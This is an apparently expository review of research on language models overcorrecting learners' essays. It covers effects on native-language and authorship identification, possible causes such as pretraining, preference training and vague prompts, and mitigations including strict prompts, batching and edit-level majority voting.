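| Learner's original | 13.0 | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Human minimal correction | 0 | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Automatic minimal correction | 9.7 | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Plain correction by gpt-4o-mini | 26.3 | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| Paraphrase by gpt-4o-mini | 54.2 | 28.7% | 25.3% |

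GPT-4o identified the writer's native language in 400 of the original essays. After people had corrected the errors, it still identified 383, so it was relying mostly on something other than errors. After gpt-4o-mini had corrected the same essays, it identified only 292. Both corrected versions were largely free of errors, so most of the difference between them must come from gpt-4o-mini changing wording that the human correctors had left alone. Qwen was worse at the task and relied more on errors, but the gap between its accuracy on human-corrected and model-corrected essays was similar, at 22 percentage points compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

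The first column of figures counts the words someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn each version into the human correction. The originals needed 13 such changes per 100 words and gpt-4o-mini's corrections needed 26, so the model's edits moved the text further from the human correction.

The distance between the model's corrections and the human version overstates the unnecessary editing somewhat, because there is more than one good way to correct most errors. Even the automatic corrections, from a program built to change as little as possible, were 9.7 changes away from the human version. The model's corrections were 2.7 times as far away as this fairer baseline. The word "improve" in the prompt also left room for extra changes, and no human editor worked from the same request.

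One Hindi speaker's essay shows the kind of wording that can reveal a writer's first language. The writer began several sentences with *As we know*. This is correct English, but according to Uluslu and colleagues it fits habits that other researchers have described in Indian English. The writer also said that English is crucial *to live well in this world*. Both phrases remained in the minimal correction and in gpt-4o-mini's plain correction, and GPT-4o identified the writer as a Hindi speaker from the original and both corrections. The paraphrase dropped one *As we know* and replaced *to live well in this world* with *navigating the world effectively*, and GPT-4o then guessed that the writer was Chinese.

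The same essay shows a weakness of the most cautious kind of correction. The learner wrote that *English as secondary language is known as across word*, probably meaning that people across the world know English as a second language. The automatic minimal correction left *is known as across word* unchanged, though no reader could follow it. The model's correction, that English as a secondary language *is referred to as a foreign language*, reads well but gives a definition, when the learner was most likely making a point about how widespread English is. A human editor could have asked the learner what the sentence meant.

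Uluslu and colleagues also checked whether meaning survived, using BERTScore, which pairs up the words of two texts and measures how close their embeddings are. Compared with the human corrections, the model's corrections scored 0.924 and its paraphrases 0.847, where 1 would be a perfect match. They take these scores as a sign that the meaning largely survived. The general meaning probably did, but BERTScore is designed to penalize synonyms and rewording only lightly, so it isn't good at detecting a lost contrast or a change from searching for something to having found it, as in the sentence shown earlier in four versions.

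The 28.7% for paraphrases probably overstates how much evidence of the writer's language was left. GPT-4o tended to default to Spanish in uncertain cases, which partly explains why it got 48% of the Spanish speakers' paraphrases right. Qwen similarly defaulted to Chinese. Some of the remaining clues were in the content, such as anecdotes about local customs, which rewording would not hide.

### Traces of an individual writer

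Native speakers leave traces in their writing too, and *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested whether those traces survive editing by a language model. Malik and Awan trained programs on the earlier writing of 50 bloggers and 20 employees of the energy company Enron to identify who wrote later posts and emails. All the texts were written before generative AI. A very small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, edited the later texts under three instructions: correct only grammar and spelling, rewrite for clarity and professionalism, or improve the writing while keeping the author's voice.

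One of the programs, LUAR, is a neural network trained to recognize writing style. It matched 81.5% of the original blog posts to the right blogger, but only 15% of the posts that the model had rewritten for clarity and professionalism. Rewrites by GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini Flash, given the same instruction, lowered accuracy nearly as much. On emails, rewriting lowered LUAR's accuracy by 52.5 percentage points.

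Correction did far less harm than rewriting. A simpler program, which counts short sequences of letters and words, lost 5 points on the blogs when the model corrected only grammar and spelling, compared with 38.5 when it rewrote them. LUAR lost 15 points when the posts were corrected by a conventional grammar checker that doesn't generate new text. This loss is still noticeable, because errors and odd punctuation are part of how people write. The 5-point figure calls for some caution, since a model this small may have made few changes, as the smaller models did in the benchmark tests.

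Asking the model to keep the author's voice helped a little with the simpler program, but the model still removed most of what LUAR relied on. The instruction may be hard to follow because a single text, without others by the same writer, gives little evidence of which features are habits.

The effect depends on what identifies the writer. In a third set of texts, Reuters news stories, LUAR's score fell by only one point after heavy rewriting. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, so the topic was enough to identify them. Malik and Awan measured only what programs can recognize, and a friend or colleague might do better or worse.

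### Variation between writers

If models push everyone's writing toward the same style, the differences between texts should shrink. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21–50% while keeping the core content.

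The complexity score averages five features of a text. Four describe vocabulary: how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same, how unpredictable the mix of words is, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and the number of words that appear only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. Variance measures how widely the scores are spread across texts. If a model makes plain writing more elaborate and elaborate writing plainer, the variance falls even if the average stays the same.

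The 21–50% figure comes from an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT. The full study by Sourati and colleagues covers more than 880,000 texts, the number that leads the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of those texts are stories, local news articles and abstracts that the researchers used to look for a trend over time.

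In all three collections, the variance of complexity fell faster, or began to fall, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is hard to tell how much of this ChatGPT caused. The variance of the abstracts had been falling since at least 2018. For the stories and abstracts, the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variance. For the news articles it did not, and their variance dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, before many reporters can have been using it.

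The experiment is better evidence because it compares the same texts before and after. It found that models usually, but not always, make texts more alike in complexity. The main results cover twelve combinations of three models, two kinds of text and two prompts. Variance fell by 21–50% in nine of them and by 16–18% in two. In the last, Llama 3 increased the variance of the abstracts by 23%. In a further set of texts, students' unedited streams of thought, GPT-3.5 left the variance unchanged under both prompts.

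None of the prompts was a plain request for correction. The closest was an instruction to rewrite the text with "the best syntax and grammar" and make any other necessary revisions, which allows almost any change. Another was an instruction to polish the text without changing its meaning. The other ten were requests to rewrite the text to make it clearer, smoother, shorter, plainer, more formal, more academic and so on.

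With GPT-3.5, the grammar prompt reduced the variance of the Reddit stories by 25%, the rephrasing prompt by 31% and the clarity prompt by 39%. These effects differ less than one might expect, but correction alone might not have such an effect, since even the grammar prompt began with "Rewrite".

To check whether the rewrites kept the meaning, Sourati and colleagues turned each text and its rewrite into embeddings and measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.95 out of 1 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated them 2.97 out of 3 on average, where 3 meant only minor differences in the information conveyed.

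This supports the claim about core content, but preserving core content is an easy standard to meet. In one story, a character tied to a chair can still twist from side to side. The plain-language rewrite says "I could still turn my body side to side", while the academic one says "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". Both give much the same facts, but only the plain-language version still sounds like someone telling a story.

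Rewriting also made writers' traits harder to infer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on texts by writers whose traits they knew, then tested the classifiers on rewritten versions. The age, gender and party labels came from speeches by members of the US Congress, and the personality, empathy and moral-value labels from questionnaires. The classifiers' scores fell by about six points on average.

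The classifiers were not very good to begin with, so even a small drop in their scores removed much of their advantage over guessing. For party, they scored 0.66 on the original speeches and 0.59 on the rewritten ones, where guessing would score 0.49. Rewriting removed between about a third and a half of the advantage for most traits, and 85% of it for age. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often mistook speakers for older people, men or Democrats.

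Part of this loss may come from the test. The classifiers were trained only on unedited text, and a classifier may default to one answer when the style is unfamiliar, as GPT-4o did with Spanish. A classifier trained on rewritten speeches might recover some of what seemed lost. The same applies to Malik and Awan's programs, which were also trained only on the authors' own writing. But anyone who knows a writer from their unedited work is in the same position as these classifiers, so the result still matters to them.

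Some of Sourati and colleagues' claims about individual cues are too strong. For example, they report that rewriting weakened the link between pronouns and extraversion, but the correlation only fell from 0.064, which was statistically significant, to 0.055, which was not. Those values are practically the same, and the link was tiny from the start. A better example of a weakened cue is the difference between men and women in their use of negative emotion words, which shrank by almost two thirds.

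Rewriting sharply reduced the number of pronouns, swear words and conversational words such as *yeah*, *oh* and *um*, and increased the number of words for positive emotions. Some writers would be glad to lose the conversational words, but neither these nor pronouns are grammatical errors.

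## Why a language model rewrites when asked to correct

The three models in Sung and colleagues' study changed the learners' essays in much the same ways, so the cause is probably something language models share. There are four main candidates. A model writes the whole text again instead of marking up the original. Its first stage of training favors probable wording, which learners often don't use. Later stages of training may reward polished answers. And users who ask a model to "proofread this" don't say how much to change. All four may contribute, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

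### Writing the whole text out again

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* gives the mathematics for error correction. If c is the instruction, x the learner's text and y the model's output, made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, then the log of the output's probability is a sum with one term for each token:

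log p(y | c, x) = log p(w₁ | c, x) + log p(w₂ | c, x, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | c, x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model calculates each token's probability from the instruction, the learner's text and the tokens it has already written. This calculation has no separate option for leaving a sentence alone, so the model returns a sentence unchanged only if it chooses the next token of the learner's text at every step.

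Small chances of a change therefore add up over a long text. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of keeping each word of a correct text, whatever it does to the others. It then leaves a 20-word sentence unchanged 82% of the time, because 0.99^20 is about 0.82. It leaves a 300-word essay unchanged only 5% of the time, and on average it changes three of the essay's words. To have the same 82% chance of leaving the essay unchanged, the model would have to keep each word with a probability of 0.9993, which means changing about one word in 1,500.

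In practice, one change often leads to another. When a model turned *Because the company that need worker* into *Companies looking to hire*, the rest of the sentence had to change to fit the new opening. If changes cluster this way, more sentences will stay unchanged than the calculation suggests, but the model will alter the others more heavily.

Removing randomness from the process solves only part of the problem. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. In the example above, the learner's word has a 99% chance at every step, so the model would always keep it. Temperature zero doesn't help where the model gives a different word the higher probability. If the model gives *opportunities* 60% and the learner's *chances* 40%, it keeps the learner's word two times in five with randomness, but replaces it every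 time at temperature zero.

Tests of GPT-4 suggest that most overcorrection is of this second kind. The same 2023 study tried ten instructions at three temperatures on practice sentences from JFLEG. The table shows the GLEU scores for four of the instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make this sound more fluent" | 24.5 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
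| "Improve the grammar of this text" | 42.7 | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| "Fix the errors in this sentence" | 54.1 | 54.2 | 53.4 |
| Fix all errors of grammar and spelling, or copy the sentence if it has none | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

Lowering GPT-4's temperature from 0.9 to 0.1 never raised its GLEU score by more than two points, whereas changing the instruction raised it by up to 36. GLEU doesn't measure overcorrection directly, but if chance had caused many of GPT-4's edits, the scores would have dropped much more at high temperatures.

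If writing the text out again were the main cause, programs that edit the original should overcorrect less. Taggers such as GECToR (2020) seem to do so, and GECToR was the most restrained of the three systems in Wu and colleagues' test. A tagger gives each word of the learner's sentence a label, which is "keep" by default. It still has to choose "keep" for every word it leaves unchanged, but that label is the same each time and is correct for most words in the training examples.

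However, GECToR was also trained on minimal corrections, which may matter more than the labels. The fine-tuned T5 in Fang and colleagues' study writes out whole sentences, as ChatGPT does, but it made far fewer unmatched changes.

Large language models can also copy text quite faithfully when that is clearly the task. Sentences in research datasets are stored with extra spaces around punctuation. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B solely to remove those spaces from sentences that people had already corrected. The model made other changes in only 6–8% of the sentences, and most of those were improvements, such as deleting the second *and* from *to a cafe and and I drank a drink*. In the BEA-2019 development set, a manual check classed the changes in 81% of the altered sentences as necessary corrections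 that the human annotators had missed. The model made an optional or mistaken change in only about one sentence in a hundred.

A more direct test compares an editing model with a rewriting model. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) built a small language model that starts with the draft and, at each step, moves a cursor, inserts a token, deletes a token or stops. Words it doesn't touch stay as they are, so it can leave a whole text unchanged by stopping immediately. Diab compared it with an ordinary model of the same size that writes out the revised text from left to right. Diab trained both models on the same examples in the same order and made the comparison at two model sizes.

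| Test | Editing model, 100M | Rewriting model, 100M | Editing model, 300M | Rewriting model, 300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing slanted wording (SARI) | 66.5 | 49.0 | 68.7 | 57.2 |
| Correcting grammar (F0.5) | 26.6 | 35.7 | 32.3 | 39.8 |
| Improving fluency (F0.5) | 28.3 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 18.7 |
| JFLEG (GLEU) | 50.6 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Already revised sentences left unchanged | 5% | 30% | 4% | 26% |

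SARI compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with those in a human revision. The editing model scored much higher on removing slanted wording, because the rewriting model changed words it should have kept. But returning all those sentences unchanged would have scored 69.1, higher than either model. The editing model also did better on fluency, though that test had only 88 sentences.

The rewriting model was better at both correcting grammar and leaving good text alone. For the last row of the table, Diab gave both models sentences that a person had already revised, along with the original instruction. To leave such a sentence unchanged, the editing model had to make only one right choice, while the rewriting model had to copy every word. If the result depended on the number of chances to go wrong, the editing model should have done much better than the rewriting model.

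This isn't a clean comparison, because the editing model started from a model that had learned to write by inserting tokens in a random order, while the rewriting model started from an ordinary language model. Diab also didn't match how much training the two had. Both are far smaller than any commercial model, so the result may not hold for larger ones. But together with the T5 and Llama results, it suggests that writing out the whole text allows a model to rewrite but isn't enough to make rewriting likely, so something else must make the new wording more probable than the old.

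### Probable wording

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, is a plausible cause. Staruch and colleagues argue that models produce fluent output partly because of this training goal and partly because instruction tuning, which teaches them to carry out requests, makes them more flexible. They don't test this explanation.

Pretraining could cause overcorrection only if learners' wording were also improbable even where it is correct, which is often plausible. *I often can smell* and *to live well in this world* break no rule of grammar, but a native speaker would be more likely to phrase them differently. But the learner's text is in the prompt, and models also learn from pretraining that passages often repeat earlier ones. The tendency to write typical English therefore conflicts with the tendency to copy, and it isn't obvious in advance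 which will be stronger.

Older error-correction systems offer some indirect evidence that the tendency to rewrite may come from pretraining. According to Staruch and colleagues, developers who trained neural networks from scratch to correct errors commonly removed error-free sentences from the training examples because the networks corrected too little. Those networks also wrote out whole sentences, but they had no general pretraining. Large language models are usually criticized for changing too much. However, they are also far larger than the older networks, and most have learned to follow instructions, so pretraining isn't the only difference.

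Staruch and colleagues reasoned that large models would need more error-free examples. To test this, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 on essays with three different proportions of sentences that needed correcting. For the lowest proportion, they used each corrected sentence twice, once as the answer to the learner's version and once as a sentence to return unchanged. The last two columns of the table convert their precision and recall into edits per 100 errors that the annotators corrected.

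| Share of training sentences with errors | Precision | Recall | Matching edits | Unmatched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 59 | 38 |
| About two thirds | 69.0 | 57.1 | 57 | 26 |
| About 40% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 53 | 21 |

Unmatched edits fell by almost half from the first row to the last, while good corrections fell by about five per 100 errors. So a model learns from its examples both how to correct an error and how often a sentence needs correcting. All three versions started from the same model, so pretraining can't permanently set the amount of editing. The experiment doesn't show where the original tendency came from.

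The pretraining explanation only partly fits the changes models make. It predicts more natural word combinations, which Sung and colleagues found. It also seems to predict more common words, but the models in their study chose rarer ones. *Smell* is much more common than *whiff*, but a model might still assign a higher probability to *catch a whiff* if, for example, it treats the essay as polished magazine prose. Since the explanation can then account for both common and rare words, it needs a separate test. One test would be to compare the probabilities that a model with only pretraining assigns to the old and new wordings in context, using only places where the learner made no mistake.

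The closest thing to such a measurement is the Scribendi score, which is higher for more predictable text. The unmodified GPT-4o did very well on it, as the pretraining explanation would lead us to expect. But removing errors also makes text more predictable, so the score can't be used to tell overcorrection from correction.

### Training that rewards polish

After pretraining, developers turn a model into an assistant in two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good responses. In preference training, people or programs compare its responses, and developers train it to produce the preferred kind more often. If people who compare two corrections choose the smoother one, as the crowdworkers in Sakaguchi and colleagues' study tended to, the model will learn to rewrite.

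The cleanest test would be to give a model the same learner texts and prompt before and after each stage. None of the evidence below comes from such a test, so it can't isolate either stage's effect on error correction.

Instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model rewrite. Flan-T5 is instruction-tuned, but it corrected too little in tests by Davis and colleagues. Small assistant models can also change too much. Diab gave already revised sentences to three of them without any extra training. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 returned none unchanged, and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 returned 15% unchanged. But without the pretrained versions of these models for comparison, we can't tell how much the tuning contributed.

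In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared models with and without general instruction tuning. They wanted models that rewrite well, and they report that the tuning made models better at it. This shows that tuned models are more able to rewrite on request, but not that they are more likely to rewrite uninvited.

Their own training method is more revealing because it shows how a preference for heavy editing can get into a model. They removed examples in which the text changed unusually little. For preference training, they replaced human raters with a formula that scored each response 1 or 0. To score 1, a response had to change enough of the text and pass an automatic check that the old and new versions implied each other. If the user wanted a shorter or longer text, the response also had to meet a condition on length. A response that only fixed three typos would have scored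 0.

The paper gives the threshold as 1.2 word edits per word of the original. That is hard to believe, because the human rewrites in its own test set averaged 0.71. The figure may be a misprint or reflect a different way of counting, but the direction of the rule is clear either way.

One of their sample rewrites shows that a rewrite can introduce an error while seeming to improve the text. In the original, every food belongs to one of the basic food groups, and chocolate is given as an example from the "fat and sugars group". The easier version lists *the five food groups* as dairy, vegetables, grains, meat and beans, and fruits, but calls chocolate *a fat and sugar food*, which fits none of the five.

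Penalizing small changes makes sense for a model whose purpose is to rewrite, but OpenAI and Anthropic may not have used a similar rule for their chatbots. *RewriteLM* shows that preference training could cause overcorrection, but not that it did so in the models people use.

Unrequested changes also appear when users ask for a rewrite and specify what should change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length by stated amounts, with requests such as "make this slightly more formal". They scored each text on these four attributes before and after the rewrite, then compared the changes with those the user had asked for.

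Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the part of the movement at right angles to the request divided by the whole movement. It runs from 0, when the text moves only along the requested line, to 1, when it moves only sideways. The best model in the main comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718, which means the typical rewrite moved slightly further sideways than along the requested line. Larger and newer models were better at judging how far to move the text, but had almost as many side effects.

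This figure somewhat overstates how much the models changed attributes the request didn't mention. Each request covered three of the four attributes, and a model could also raise the figure by overdoing one of those three and neglecting another. A second comparison is easier to interpret. When the request was to make a text harder to read and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal as well. It could have made the text harder without doing so, because the difficulty measure depends on the length of sentences and words, while the formality measure rises with more nouns and adjectives and falls with more pronouns and verbs. The models that corrected learners' essays also added adjectives and nominalizations, so this may be the same side effect.

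Difficult texts are often formal, so the model could have learned to associate the two in pretraining. It had more trouble with requests that went against this association, such as one for harder but less formal text. Nothing in the comparison, including the average distance between the target and the result, shows whether pretraining or later training was responsible.

Randomness doesn't explain the side effects either, because in the main comparison the models always took the most probable token. Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the request helped more. With four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 8B came closer to the request than GPT-4.1 did with one. So the model could produce well-targeted rewrites, but they were rarely its most probable ones.

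The most useful evidence on rewards comes from Chang and colleagues' further training of Llama 3.1 8B, this time with only difficulty and formality as attributes. Before this training, the model copied the original exactly in 13% of cases. When they rewarded it for getting close to the requested result, the copying stopped, and the overlap between original and rewrite fell from 0.86 to 0.53, where 1 is an exact copy. When they rewarded it only for avoiding side effects, orthogonality, the measure of those side effects, fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but the model became worse at making the requested change.

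The same model therefore edited more boldly or more carefully depending on the reward. That makes the preference-training explanation credible, though the reward was again a formula and the model was asked to rewrite text, not correct it. Also, not all judges reward heavy editing. In Diab's tests, a recent OpenAI model compared the outputs of the two smaller models and gave 59% of its preferences to the editing model, even though that model changed less in some tasks. Since these models often damage the text, the judge may have favored the one that did less harm.

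### Requests that don't specify how much to change

Human proofreaders disagree about how far their job extends, so the word "proofread" leaves a model room to rewrite, and "improve" leaves even more. If this vagueness causes overcorrection, a more precise instruction should reduce it, which is easy to test.

GPT-4's scores in the table of instructions and temperatures support this explanation. On JFLEG, it scored 60.1 when told to fix errors or else copy the sentence, but only 24.5 when told to "Make this sound more fluent", even though JFLEG's human corrections are themselves fluency edits. Leaving every sentence in the test set uncorrected scores 40.5, so GPT-4's fluency edits evidently went far beyond those of the human editors.

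When prompted to "Improve the grammar of this text", a language model rewrote a learner's sentence that was clumsy but had no clear grammatical error. The sentence began with *But* and said that ideas about how to solve a problem *will actually give you a solution*. The model suggested *Generating ideas for how to solve this problem will help you find a solution*. This weakens the learner's claim to say only that ideas help. It also drops *but*, which presumably marked a contrast with the previous sentence.

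Only part of the gap between instructions comes from their meaning. GPT-4 scored 45.2 when asked to "correct this to standard English". Putting quotation marks around the learner's sentence lowered the score to 42.9, and labeling the sentence and the space for its correction raised it to 49.5, although the request was essentially the same each time. Some instructions also led the models to add comments such as "(no change)", which lowered their scores without altering the learner's words. The best instruction largely prevented these comments, so restraint in editing doesn't explain all of its advantage.

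The spacing experiment is better evidence that a precise request helps. Llama 3.1 70B had a task that left little room for interpretation, and it made almost no unnecessary changes. Correcting grammar can't be as narrow a task, because deciding what counts as an error takes judgment.

Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, however. Karpo and Chernodub adapted their plain prompt from the best of these ten instructions. It hardly invites rewriting, yet most of the 2026 models still overcorrected. Stricter instructions helped a great deal, so models can limit their edits, but they need more explicit directions than a human editor would expect.

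OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, asked them to respect both the explicit wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. Its examples of misunderstandings include a user losing all their files after asking for help to "clean up my desktop". It recommended asking clarifying questions where appropriate.

OpenAI also explained why default rules are useful when a request leaves something open. For example, someone who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or just the code. OpenAI argued that a model would behave less predictably if it worked out which to provide from general principles each time. A request to proofread similarly leaves open how much to edit.

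OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. The company argued in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new edition drops most of the style rules; more therefore depends on the model's judgment.

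In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar in philosophy to an earlier one and welcomed its longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the different possibilities and seek clarification as needed. He quotes a passage that criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

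Someone who asks for a grammar check and gets a new style could fairly complain that the model went beyond the request. The model could avoid this by making minimal corrections and offering more fluent wording separately. But the principle of serving the user's intent can also support a rewrite, if the model infers that a learner who asks for correct grammar wants to sound like a native speaker. Such general guidance therefore doesn't determine how much to edit.

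Models also don't always follow their written guidance. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec acknowledged that OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, describes itself as crucial to Claude's training and says that it directly shapes the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most restrained of the models that Karpo and Chernodub tested with their plain prompt, but differences in the training data or the ratings could explain that as easily as anything in the constitution.

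## Experiments that hold models to minimal edits

Researchers have tried to prevent overcorrection by writing stricter prompts, changing how much text a model corrects at once, filtering its edits and training it further. These methods all reduce unnecessary changes, but they usually leave more errors uncorrected.

### Stricter prompts

Karpo and Chernodub built up their instructions in stages, starting with a plain request to fix all errors. The second version also told the model to make the smallest possible edits, not to rewrite or paraphrase, and to leave style and fluency alone. Later versions added eight learner sentences with their human corrections, a list of the 25 error types that ERRANT uses, or both.

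They compared the prompts on the BEA-2019 development essays, one sentence at a time. Scores are lower on these essays than on the test essays because each sentence has one reference correction instead of five. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with precision and recall converted into edits per 100 errors that the annotators corrected.

| Prompt | Matching edits | Unmatched edits | F0.5 |
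|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 51 | 38 | 56.2 |
| Ban on rewriting | 31 | 13 | 55.8 |
| Ban and error types | 34 | 16 | 56.6 |
| Ban and examples | 41 | 21 | 58.8 |
| Ban, examples and error types | 41 | 21 | 59.3 |

The ban removed about 25 unmatched edits but also 20 good corrections, so the score hardly changed. It raised the F0.5 of the other six models by 1.1 to 10.9 points. Recall fell by 6 to 22 points across the models. The ban limits models to fixing "clear" errors, and a badly chosen verb or preposition may not seem clear enough.

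Adding examples restored half of the corrections Opus had lost, and recall rose for six of the seven models. Examples probably help because they show what annotators do and don't correct, which is hard to state as a rule. They helped even though the correction in one of the eight introduces a new mistake, ending *than say saying something stupid*.

The list of error types had much less effect. Adding it to the examples raised Opus's score by half a point and also helped Gemini 3.1-Pro, but slightly lowered the scores of the other five models. Karpo and Chernodub meant the list to rule out any edit that fits none of its 25 types. But those types include wrong choices of noun, verb and adjective, and a catch-all for complex errors. Changing *chances* to *opportunities* would fit under noun choice, so the list gives a model little reason to leave *chances* alone.

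### Prompts optimized for one model

Karpo and Chernodub then used Claude Opus 4.6 to revise the longest of these prompts for particular models, with occasional guidance from a researcher. At each step, Claude broke down the target model's results by type of error, read examples of its mistakes, and proposed one change to the prompt. The change stayed only if the overall F0.5 score on the development essays rose and the targeted type of error improved. They assessed about 100 candidate prompts for each model.

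The prompt for Google's Gemini models replaces the 25 types with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. It forbids synonym swaps and allows only a few punctuation changes. It also includes the instruction "When in doubt, leave the original unchanged. Every unnecessary edit is a mistake."

The next table compares Gemini 3.1-Pro at three stages with the best fine-tuned single model on BEA-2019. The counts are for the BEA-2019 test essays.

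| System | Matching edits | Unmatched edits | F0.5 on BEA-2019 | F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one sentence at a time | 74 | 65 | 56.5 | 48.3 |
| Ban, examples and error types, 15 sentences at a time | 68 | 24 | 72.9 | 62.6 |
| Optimized prompt, 15 sentences at a time | 66 | 14 | 78.3 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned by Staruch and colleagues | 67 | 14 | 78.7 | 68.9 |

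The last two systems scored 78.32 and 78.70 on BEA-2019, a gap too small to mean much. Gemini reached that level without further training, though it took several hundred words of instruction to limit its edits.

Some of the last gain probably comes from learning the annotators' habits. The optimized prompt for Claude, for example, includes a rule to correct *I was tired, I went home* by splitting it into two sentences, though *I was tired, so I went home* would be just as good. Following such a rule raises the score without reducing overcorrection, and other annotators may have different habits. On CoNLL-2014, the optimized prompts slightly lowered the scores of three of the seven models.

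The prompts don't always suit other models either. Gemini's prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the development essays by almost a point, but with the same prompt Qwen3-8B corrected fewer than 7% of the errors.

### Correcting many sentences at once

Karpo and Chernodub sent sentences in batches to save time and money, and found that most models edited less this way. They tested batches of up to 120 unrelated sentences from the development essays, using the prompt with the ban, examples and error types.

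| Model | Sentences per batch | Sentences left unchanged | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Scribendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 1 | 33.8% | 59.0 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 15 | 42.6% | 63.0 | 45.2 | 58.4 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 120 | 50.5% | 64.9 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 43.8% | 55.1 | 32.8 | 48.5 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 59.9% | 63.8 | 24.8 | 48.5 | 0.34 |
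| Qwen3-8B | 120 | 80.7% | 65.9 | 11.4 | 33.6 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 44.6% | 62.7 | 36.5 | 54.8 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 46.4% | 65.0 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 | 48.0% | 64.4 | 40.7 | 57.7 | 0.38 |

Leaving more sentences unchanged is an improvement only up to a point. Staruch and colleagues count about a third of these sentences as error-free. Gemini left about that share unchanged when it received them one at a time, so it may have overcorrected mostly by making extra changes to sentences that did need correcting. In batches of 120, it left half of them unchanged, so at least 18% of all the sentences had errors but got no correction. For Qwen3-8B, the equivalent figure is at least 48%.

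Moderate batches offer a better tradeoff. When the batch size rose from one sentence to 15, Gemini made about seven fewer good corrections per 100 errors and ten fewer unmatched edits. The Scribendi score, which is higher for predictable wording, fell for every model as the batches grew from one sentence to 120. This was partly because the models followed the prompt and left more awkward phrases alone.

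Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that batching works through attention dilution. A language model uses attention to weight the tokens in its input when it calculates the next one. The weights add up to one, so more text leaves less weight for each token on average. They suggest that a model with a full batch has enough attention to correct obvious errors but not to polish the style.

They did not test this, and two of their models don't fit it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected more errors in large batches, and its share of sentences with six or more changed words rose from 2.7% to 4.2%. Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. A model partway through a batch may instead imitate its own earlier answers, many of which repeat the original sentence unchanged. If so, it should edit the first sentences of a batch more heavily than the last, whereas dilution should affect them all.

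Most of the models didn't rewrite more when they had to write out more text at once. This is further evidence that having to reproduce the text isn't the main cause of overcorrection. But the test used shuffled sentences, and the results might be different for a connected essay.

### Keeping only the edits that recur

A model that corrects the same sentence several times, with some randomness, won't always make the same changes. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, use this to filter out unnecessary edits. They generate eight corrections of a sentence, extract the edits from each with ERRANT or a similar program, and count how many of the eight contain each edit. They then apply the edits that reach a chosen threshold to the learner's original sentence and discard the rest.

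Suppose a learner writes *My brother work in a big shop and he makes a party every month*. The table shows an invented set of edits.

| Edit | Needed? | Outputs with this edit | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *work* → *works* | Yes | 8 | Kept | Kept |
| *makes* → *throws* | Yes | 4 | Kept | Dropped |
| *makes* → *has* | Yes | 3 | Dropped | Dropped |
| *makes* → *hosts* | Yes | 1 | Dropped | Dropped |
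| *big* → *large* | No | 5 | Kept | Dropped |
| *shop* → *store* | No | 8 | Kept | Kept |

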